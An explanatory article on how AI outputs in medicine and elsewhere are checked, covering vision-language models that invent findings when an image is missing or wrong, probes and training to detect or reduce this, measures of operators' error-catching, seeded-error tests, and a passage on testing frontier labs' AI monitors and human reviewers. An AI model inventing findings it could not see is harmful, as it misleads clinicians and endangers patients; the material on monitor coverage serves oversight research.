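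When a model invents a finding because it did not receive the scan, its answer has the usual format and tone, so nothing in it reveals the failure. The operator may also have the scan open in another window and assume that the model received the same file. If the invented finding happens to be correct, comparing it with the scan won't expose the fault, which will still be there for the next patient. Software can catch a missing file by counting the images before it sends the question, but that check won't catch a blank image or another patient's scan.

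Current models handle blank images better, at least when their instructions offer an alternative to answering. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, by giving them a plain grey image with a medical question. None reported the finding in any of 183 cases, and all asked for a better image. However, the instructions had offered that option, and a grey image is not quite the same as no image.

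*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that instructions made a large difference. A quarter of the images matched the question. The others were black, from the wrong field, or from the right field but for another question. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 answered without expressing doubt for about 97% of the unsuitable images, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for about 76%. When the prompt told the models to first classify whether the image suited the question, the figures fell to about 24% and 15%. The ordinary-prompt figures are probably too high, because grading was based only on whether the model expressed doubt and may have counted answers that accurately described the wrong image.

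### Detecting mirages before the operator reads them

Miah and colleagues also built a detector that runs before the model answers. It uses a separate, existing image model to measure how closely parts of the image match the words of the question. The detector let through about 10% of unsuitable images. On chest X-rays, though, the matching score was no better than chance at telling the right patient's image from another patient's, because a question about a lung matches any chest X-ray.

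Another approach is to look for signs of a mirage inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of two open models as they answered questions with the image present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, and grounded if the model said it could not answer when the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the internal activity.

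On radiology questions, a probe of the larger model's internal activity (Qwen3-VL-32B) was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the answers scored 59%, so the internal activity seems to contain information that the wording does not. The probe scored only about 57% on two other benchmarks. A different probe, which used the change in activity between runs with and without the image, reached 96% on the radiology questions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the labels also came from comparing those two runs.

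Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text and ignores the image, while in the other it builds something like a false image internally. If so, removing clues from the questions would reduce only the text-based kind. The evidence is a correlation, as the researchers say, and nobody has yet changed the internal activity to see whether the mirages stop. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

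### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, argue that ordinary training permits mirages. Training pushes a model to predict the right answer from a question and an image. The best model that ignores the image does worse than the best possible model by exactly the amount of information the image adds:

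> loss when ignoring the image − lowest possible loss = I(A; V | Q)

I(A; V | Q) is how much information the image V adds about the answer A once the model has the question Q. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the answer is "yes" in half of the training examples, a model that ignores the image loses one bit of information per question. If the answer is "yes" in 95% of them, it loses only 0.29 bits, so training does much less to make the model use the image.

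Training data also rarely pair a question with a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns how to respond when this happens. Ahmed and colleagues propose that it answers as if it had the image that most often accompanies such a question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why models that invent a diagnosis tend to report disease. The paper assumes this part of the account and does not test it directly.

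The proposed remedy has two stages. The first trains the link between the encoder and the language model to match each question with its correct image rather than wrong ones. The second presents each question four times, with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

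The researchers applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs. The models produced mirages for 45 to 88% of the unsuitable images before training and 3 to 18% afterwards. The table shows results for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with those after training averaged over four runs.

| Image supplied with the question | Error counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
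| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method almost eliminated mirages when the image was blank, but helped much less when the image was of the expected type but the wrong one, such as another patient's X-ray. The false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs and reached 44% in one run of another model.

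Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often images are unsuitable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests contain another patient's scan. At the rates in the table, training would reduce the expected number of mirages from about four to two or three, but it would raise false refusals from about 26 to 147. A refusal takes up the operator's time but does not mislead them, because they can see it.

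In one comparison run, the researchers trained the same model only on questions with correct images, and its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own well-matched scans might therefore get better answers on those scans but far more mirages when an upload fails. The mirage rates in this study are probably overestimates, since human annotators agreed with the automated judge on only about 60% of the answers it labelled as mirages, but the judge and the annotators ranked the versions of the model in the same order.

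### Removing the image to see whether the answer changes

The simplest test for a mirage is to ask the same question again without the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend this as a standard part of evaluation, reasoning that a model whose answers stay the same is not relying on the image. A single unchanged answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have used the image properly even if it could also have guessed the answer from the text.

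Other information supplied with an image can also make the image look unimportant. In *ModaLens* (2026), a medical model answered 93.1% of questions correctly when given an image and a written report, and 91.3% when given only the report. The report contained most of what the model needed, so the small drop is little evidence of how well the model could read an image if the report were wrong.

A changed answer after the image is removed is also ambiguous, because it partly reflects how the model behaves when it has no image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested two open models by swapping in another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. Gemma 4 26B changed 54% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48%, so both used the image, but both also kept about half of their answers when they should have changed them. Removing the X-ray made Gemma seem to rely on the image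 far more, because it then declined every question about findings while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers. The models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region radiologists had marked than when it didn't, so their confidence could not have warned an operator.

Gurram and colleagues erased only the lesion, such as a tumour or polyp, and used software to fill the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, they left the lesion in place and made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image, to check that models were not just reacting to signs of editing. The table gives results for three of the nine models.

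| Model | Images with a lesion answered correctly | Lesion reported after erasure | Finding reported on unedited image without a lesion | Finding reported on grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0% |

A test that removes the whole image would suggest, correctly, that these models depend on it. However, they often report a lesion even when only the lesion has been removed, so something else in the picture must be prompting the answer. This rate ranged from 41% to 62% across the nine models. Their accuracy on images with a lesion differed by less than six points, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed how much they differed in reporting absent lesions.

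Two specialists, one for each type of image, checked 36 of the erasures without knowing which images were edited, and judged that the finding was still present in 16. On the 20 they accepted, the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time. This sample is small, and more radiologists are still reading the images. Bad erasures don't affect the figures for unedited images, though some of those images may contain real abnormalities that the dataset's labels missed.

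The wording of the question also seemed to matter. In colonoscopy images with the polyp erased, the models reported a finding in 27% of cases when the question named a polyp and in 52% when it asked more generally, for instance about any abnormality. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of questions used different images and "yes" to the general question could be correct if the image showed another abnormality.

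Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and was still correct on 84.9% of the images with a lesion. On pairs of unedited frames from the same patient's colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it was trained from. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a hospital whose images it had not trained on, but Gurram and colleagues could not show that it beat the best of the three commercial models they compared it with.

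## How to measure whether operators catch errors

To measure how often operators notice a model's errors, researchers need to have them judge outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong, without telling them which are which. This gives a hit rate, the share of wrong outputs the operator flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs the operator flags. Neither means much alone, since an operator who flags every output has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

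### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory converts the two rates into sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). It assumes that the operator forms an overall impression of how wrong each output looks, and that these impressions follow two bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. The curves overlap because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. In the standard version, both curves have the same spread, and sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The operator flags every output that looks more wrong than some cut-off, and c is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres.

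The curve for wrong outputs is therefore centred at d′/2 and the curve for correct outputs at −d′/2. The hit rate is the share of the first curve that lies above c, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the second. The function z turns such a share back into a distance in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. This gives two equations:

> z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c
>
> z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c

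Subtracting the second from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c:

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means the operator flags correct outputs as often as wrong ones. A positive c means the operator leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means the operator leans towards flagging them. The table compares two operators who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Operator A has the same rates as the operator in the first section's example.

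| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 30 | 40 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 95 | about 238 |

Operator B catches ten more errors but is no better at recognising them. The extra catches come from flagging more of everything, including about 143 more correct outputs. If a training course turned operators like A into operators like B, it would look successful from hit rates alone, although it had only made people more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about software design. Users of two systems can be equally accurate overall but make different kinds of mistakes, because the systems lead them to demand different amounts of evidence.

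The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. This happens often in short tests. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who design tests of how well people work with AI, use a standard correction that adds half a case to each count:

> corrected hit rate = (errors flagged + 0.5) ÷ (errors shown + 1)

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. An operator who catches ten errors out of ten has a corrected hit rate of 95.5%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 has a corrected rate of 99.5%. If their false-alarm rates are equal, the second operator's d′ is about 0.9 higher purely because the test was longer. Comparisons of near-perfect operators therefore need tests of similar length.

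A single d′ can also hide differences between types of error. If an operator catches all of the glaring errors, which make up half of a model's errors, but does no better than chance on the plausible other half, the overall d′ would look respectable without describing performance on either half. Reporting hit rates separately for each type of error is safer, at least for the types that would do the most harm.

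### How readily an operator should flag

Whether A or B does the job better depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the prevalence. Before looking at an output, the operator faces odds of p/(1 − p) that it is wrong. Looking at it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that impression comes from a wrong output than from a correct one. Flagging is worthwhile when the new odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to flag when:

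> likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

At a prevalence of 5%, the first bracket is 0.95/0.05, or 19. At a neutral criterion (c = 0), the two curves are equally high, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This criterion is therefore best only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For other ratios, the best c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d′. The table applies this formula to an operator with A's sensitivity.

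| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 12% | 0.4% | about 10 |
| 19 | 0 | 78% | 22% | about 249 |
| 100 | −1.08 | 97% | 62% | about 641 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this operator should accept almost everything, because errors are rare and the operator's suspicions are often mistaken. If a miss is 100 times worse, the operator should flag most of the correct outputs too. At five minutes per flag, that means more than 50 hours of extra work for every 1,000 outputs. An operator with a deadline can't do that much, and the formula doesn't account for this because it gives every false alarm the same weight, no matter how many came before it.

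A's criterion is the best one if a miss is about nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and B's is the best if a miss is about 22 times as harmful. An organisation can't tell which of them is too trusting until it decides how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance this way, as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Their version of the formula also counts the value of correct decisions, which matters if, for example, a justified flag brings a benefit beyond avoiding the harm of a miss.

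The best criterion also changes when the model improves. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, a neutral criterion is best only when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who flags fewer outputs after an upgrade may therefore be adjusting sensibly rather than growing complacent, and only measuring d′ can help distinguish the two. Operators also act on the consequences they perceive, which Gaube and colleagues list among the influences on how people interpret signs of trouble. For example, a doctor whose colleagues complain about every unnecessary call to radiology may flag fewer outputs than would be best for patients.

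*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) points out that detection software has its own threshold, which may differ from the operator's. If the developer of a head-scan tool lowers the score at which it marks a bleed, more of its marks will be false and fewer bleeds will go unmarked. The operator should then be quicker to doubt marks and slower to doubt unmarked scans, so a single criterion for doubting "the AI's outputs" would not suit both kinds of scan.

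### Measures based on changed answers

Most research on AI advice measures how people change their minds, not whether they catch the AI's errors. In the usual design, a person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this kind of design.

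The measures are easiest to compare on one set of data. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets of over 41,000 choices between two answers, made by 1,229 people, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or whether a video was fake. If nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, as their model assumes, their averages imply roughly the following numbers per 1,000 cases.

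| AI's answer | Person's first answer | Cases | Final answer matches the AI | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 210 | 71 | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | 130 | 26 | 104 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The 26 cases in which a right answer became wrong are negative consultations. There are at least four reasonable denominators for calculating their rate.

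| Share of | Cases | Negative consultation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| Cases where the person and the AI first disagreed | 340 | 7.6% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 230 | 11.3% |
| Cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | 130 | 20% |

The first figure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, so it reflects the whole system more than the people. The last measures how well people resist bad advice when they already have the right answer. A rate such as the 7% in the pathology experiment can be compared with another study's figure only if both use the same denominator. With any of these denominators, the negative consultation rate doesn't count the benefit of good advice, so someone who never listens to the AI gets a perfect score.

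Two further measures deal with both sides. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give them as:

> relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
>
> relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the data above, relative AI reliance is 71/210, or 34%, and relative self-reliance is 104/130, or 80%. For a two-way choice, relative self-reliance is 100% minus the last negative consultation rate in the table.

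Either measure can mislead when read alone. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people diagnose fictitious patients with help from two models, one trained on balanced data and one on data with far too many cases of dengue fever. People largely stopped taking the skewed model's advice, including when it was right. Relative AI reliance fell from 55% with the balanced model to 12% with the skewed one, while relative self-reliance rose from an average of 58% to 75%. The rise alone would suggest that people had become better at resisting errors.

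Both measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. Von Felten and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody can tell whether such a person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. That is a good reason when measuring the AI's influence, but a poor one when measuring whether errors get through, because it excludes the 100 cases in which both were wrong. People ended up rejecting 104 of the 230 wrong AI answers, a hit rate of 45%, compared with 80% for relative self-reliance.

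Definitions of "over-reliance" vary even more. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, which would be 126 of 230 cases here, or 55%. The formula in their appendix counts only right answers that became wrong and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 8% from the same data.

Some papers also use signal detection terms the other way round. For Berger and colleagues, following correct advice is a "hit" and following wrong advice is a "false alarm", whereas here a hit means flagging a wrong output. The conversion is:

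> hit rate here = 100% − their false-alarm rate
>
> false-alarm rate here = 100% − their hit rate

When people disagreed with the AI, they followed its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. If a hit means rejecting wrong advice, as it does here, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%. Redefining a hit as following correct advice leaves d′ at about 0.43 but changes c from −0.63 to 0.63, because z(1 − x) equals −z(x). Either way, people tended to reject advice that contradicted them and were poor at telling good advice from bad.

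The results also depend on which cases are counted. Over all 1,000 cases, including those where the person and the AI agreed, the hit rate is 45% and the false-alarm rate 18%, so d′ is about 0.79 and c is about 0.52. The same people now appear to lean towards accepting the AI's output, whereas they appeared to favour their own judgement when only disagreements were counted. The figures for all outputs are the relevant ones for an organisation that wants to know how many errors reach a patient or a target list.

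When the answer is a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image, researchers can use the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 55%, they have moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down.) The weight is the same whether the correct figure was 42%, in which case the pathologist ended up further from it, or 58%, in which case they ended up closer. To show whether people detect errors, a study has to report the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice, because equal weights mean that people aren't telling the two apart.

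The fraction is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the AI's. Someone who moves from 59% to 62% after seeing 60% has a weight of 3, and if the first estimate equals the AI's, the weight is undefined. Excluding these cases again removes the ones in which the person and the AI may have made the same mistake. An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the AI's number, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

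All these measures except the hit and false-alarm rates require the operator to answer first without the AI. Operators in a live system seldom record such an answer, since the AI's output is usually on the screen when they start. Asking them for one takes time and may change how they treat the advice. Most of the evidence also comes from people unlike these operators. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were crowd workers or other lay people.

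### Fictitious threats in baggage screening

Evaluators can measure the hit rate during real work by placing known mistakes among real outputs. Airports have the longest record of this kind of test. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce such tests at checkpoints under the name threat image projection.

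The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag. The system records whether the screener detected each inserted item and also displays a message after a miss. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold must have extra training.

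Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, with about 1.2 million fictitious threat items and 728 screeners. To find out how many items it takes to tell screeners apart, they measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than luck. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%.

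A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. They found that reliability grew with the number of items as a standard formula predicts:

> new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If 100 items give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 items and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At this airport, 2.9% of bags received a fictitious item, so presenting 390 items would take more than 13,000 bags.

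Easy images make scores less informative because nearly everyone does well. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports a reliability above 0.7 for checked baggage but no more than 0.58 for cabin baggage. It offers two possible explanations for the lower figure, one of which is that hit rates on the cabin images were high.

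Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on fictitious threats with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more fictitious threats tended to do better in the covert tests. This is the strongest published evidence here that catching seeded errors reflects the ability to catch real ones, although an earlier study found a modest correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another.

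Results collected throughout a shift can also show when detection gets worse. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

The usual airport system records hits and misses but not false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect score, so d′ and c can't be calculated from these data. Systems that show complete stored images of bags, some with threats and some without, can measure both hit and false-alarm rates. The lack of false-alarm data matters when airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, as some do, because the easiest way to raise a hit rate is to lower the criterion.

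### Seeding errors among AI outputs

The same method can test people who check AI outputs. The tester takes a verified output, introduces one error, places it among ordinary outputs and records whether the operator flags it. The evidence available to the operator must contradict the error, because otherwise the operator could catch it only by luck. The tester should also record what the operator objected to, since an operator who rejects a report because of its date format has not caught the false diagnosis in it.

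Peh and colleagues at the Straits Institute for Applied AI are developing a commercial test that measures whether operators catch errors. Candidates work with a live model, and in one format they correct a draft it has written. The researchers first tried telling the model to include a falsehood, but it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which gave the test away. They now use a program to insert errors after the model has replied. These errors are claims the source doesn't support and important omissions, both of which are common in machine-written summaries.

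One test of whether operators catch errors puts true but surprising statements alongside the errors in an AI's draft. Candidates must correct the errors and leave the true statements alone, because counting only the errors caught would reward candidates for being suspicious of everything. The test records time but does not score it, since a candidate who sends the draft unread will always be the fastest. So far, the researchers have tried the grading only on simulated candidates.

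Seeding errors in live work, unlike in an exam, can endanger patients. A hospital can't leave a false "no bleeding" result in a patient's record, so the software has to reveal the seeded error as soon as the operator accepts it and before anyone gives a drug. Even then, the test takes some time away from the patient's care. Seeding errors in closed cases avoids the danger, but the operator may notice that nothing is at stake.

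### What can distort the results

Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a representative sample of X-ray images with projected threats. Of these, 24% had visible artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through a shoe. In their later study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners searched 600 such images with and without the threat. Threats were easier to find when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. The odd angles lowered the airport's miss rate only slightly, from an estimated 12.8% to 11.7%.

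Operators may catch planted errors more easily than errors the AI made itself. A nurse would quickly notice a drug dose that a tester had changed by a factor of 100, whereas a model's own errors are plausible by construction. Peh and colleagues found that their model corrected every planted error in 15 runs when it received the draft together with the source. An operator could therefore pass some of these tests by asking the AI to check its own work, but that would not catch errors the AI can't detect. The best errors to plant are probably real ones that the same model made earlier and someone caught.

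Seeding also makes errors more common, and people are more likely to notice errors when they are more common, as the next section explains. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and the tester adds seeded errors to another 3%, operators see about four times as many errors as usual. A hit rate measured in a one-week trial may therefore be too high for the weeks after seeding stops. Airports avoid this problem by permanently including fictitious threats in screeners' work, partly to keep screeners used to finding something.

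Laboratory studies inflate the prevalence of errors much more. The two models that von Felten and colleagues used were wrong on about 18% and 27% of test cases, but the researchers showed participants 30 right and 30 wrong outputs from each. They did this because reliance measures need plenty of wrong advice and the two models had to appear equally accurate. If an operator has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 86% of their flags are justified when half the outputs are wrong, compared with 24% when 5% are wrong. Participants therefore have good reason to flag more readily than they would in ordinary work, so the hit rate measured in the laboratory may be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

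Operators who know about a test may be more careful. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the system monitored them, which is one reason the comparison with covert tests was valuable. A permanent testing programme is hard to keep secret, but operators can know that seeded errors exist without knowing when to expect them. If every test takes place on a Monday, the results may not reflect performance on other days.

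Small samples are the most common weakness and the easiest to calculate. Suppose an operator catches all 30 seeded errors. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

> highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An operator who catches all 30 seeded errors could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence, because someone who misses 9.5% of errors has a 5% chance of catching 30 in a row. At the same confidence level, showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 seeded errors without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If the operator misses one error in 20, the rate could be as high as 22%. These figures also assume that seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones, which cannot be established by adding more seeded errors.

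Many operators see too few outputs to encounter enough seeded errors quickly. A doctor who receives 20 AI results a day, 3% of them with seeded errors, would need 167 working days to encounter 100 such errors. A hospital can reach that number much sooner by pooling results across a department, but a good average can hide one doctor who accepts every result.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, has seeded failures into records of AI agents' work to test the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its paper *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) reports that no company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that both the monitors and the reviewers miss.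 They cite the example of US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of patients. They expect such tests to overstate real detection, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

A test of the human reviewers alone would have to place flaws directly in their queue. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people review about 50 of them, so a flaw seeded earlier in the process would seldom reach a reviewer. If 3% of the reviewed records were seeded, reviewers would take more than a year to see 100 flaws. Seeding a larger share would shorten the test, but reviewers would then see far more flaws than usual.

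## Why people accept wrong AI outputs

An operator who accepts a wrong output may have skipped the check, or may have checked and missed the mistake. The operator might also have made the same mistake without the AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this possibility by comparing people who did the same task with and without a fictitious AI. In the study, 169 psychology students looked at 60 images of made-up tissue and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. About half the students also saw the AI's answer, which was wrong on ten of the images. Those students misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten, against 0.69 for students without the AI. The wrong answers therefore added about 1.5 errors in ten, although the images showed all the evidence the students needed.

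### Anchoring on the first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Operators may anchor on the AI's output if it is on the screen when they start work. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Do as AI say* that the output can also steer attention, because people look for features that fit the advice. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at an X-ray may find a shadow that could be pneumonia and stop looking.

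One of the largest effects comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

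| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product. Sánchez points out that the simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the test images, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, but the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

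The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these readers would have scored 60% alone, for example, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones removed about 40.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, so experience seems to have protected them completely, whereas in the mammography study it did so only partly. The difference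 may be because a reader can check a marked blood vessel by looking at it, while a BI-RADS category is a matter of judgement.

When AI leaves an image unmarked, that can also influence the person reading it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in ordinary work.

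Short deadlines seem to strengthen anchoring, as the next section discusses.

### Fluent wording

People judge a speaker's credibility partly from pauses, hesitations and rephrasing. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, argue that because AI outputs often lack these cues, people may mistake their smoothness for confidence. This is plausible, but Sánchez searched the clinical literature up to August 2026 and found no direct test of it. Such a test would give people the same false claim in fluent and in hesitant wording. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, people accepted more wrong answers after training made the model's arguments more consistent, but the training also changed the evidence the answers cited.

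Qazi and colleagues ran the best-known trial of wrong advice from a language model, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In summer 2025, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, alongside their usual resources. Half received the model's own recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

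Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because only half the cases contained errors, the difference on those cases would be about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

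NEJM Clinician calls the problem a "fluency trap", but the trial can't show that fluency caused the errors, because both groups read fluent text. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy and is discussed with the other remedies below.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

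In a reply to Qazi and colleagues' trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague does similar harm. If they are right, the trial measured how doctors respond to advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result.

Wrong advice can mislead people whether they believe it came from an AI or a human. In a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight, but some participants believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this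 did not affect their diagnoses. An operator's stated distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that they check its output carefully.

Doctors in that study varied widely in their susceptibility to wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% never did. Among the other doctors, about 42% did so every time and 17% never did.

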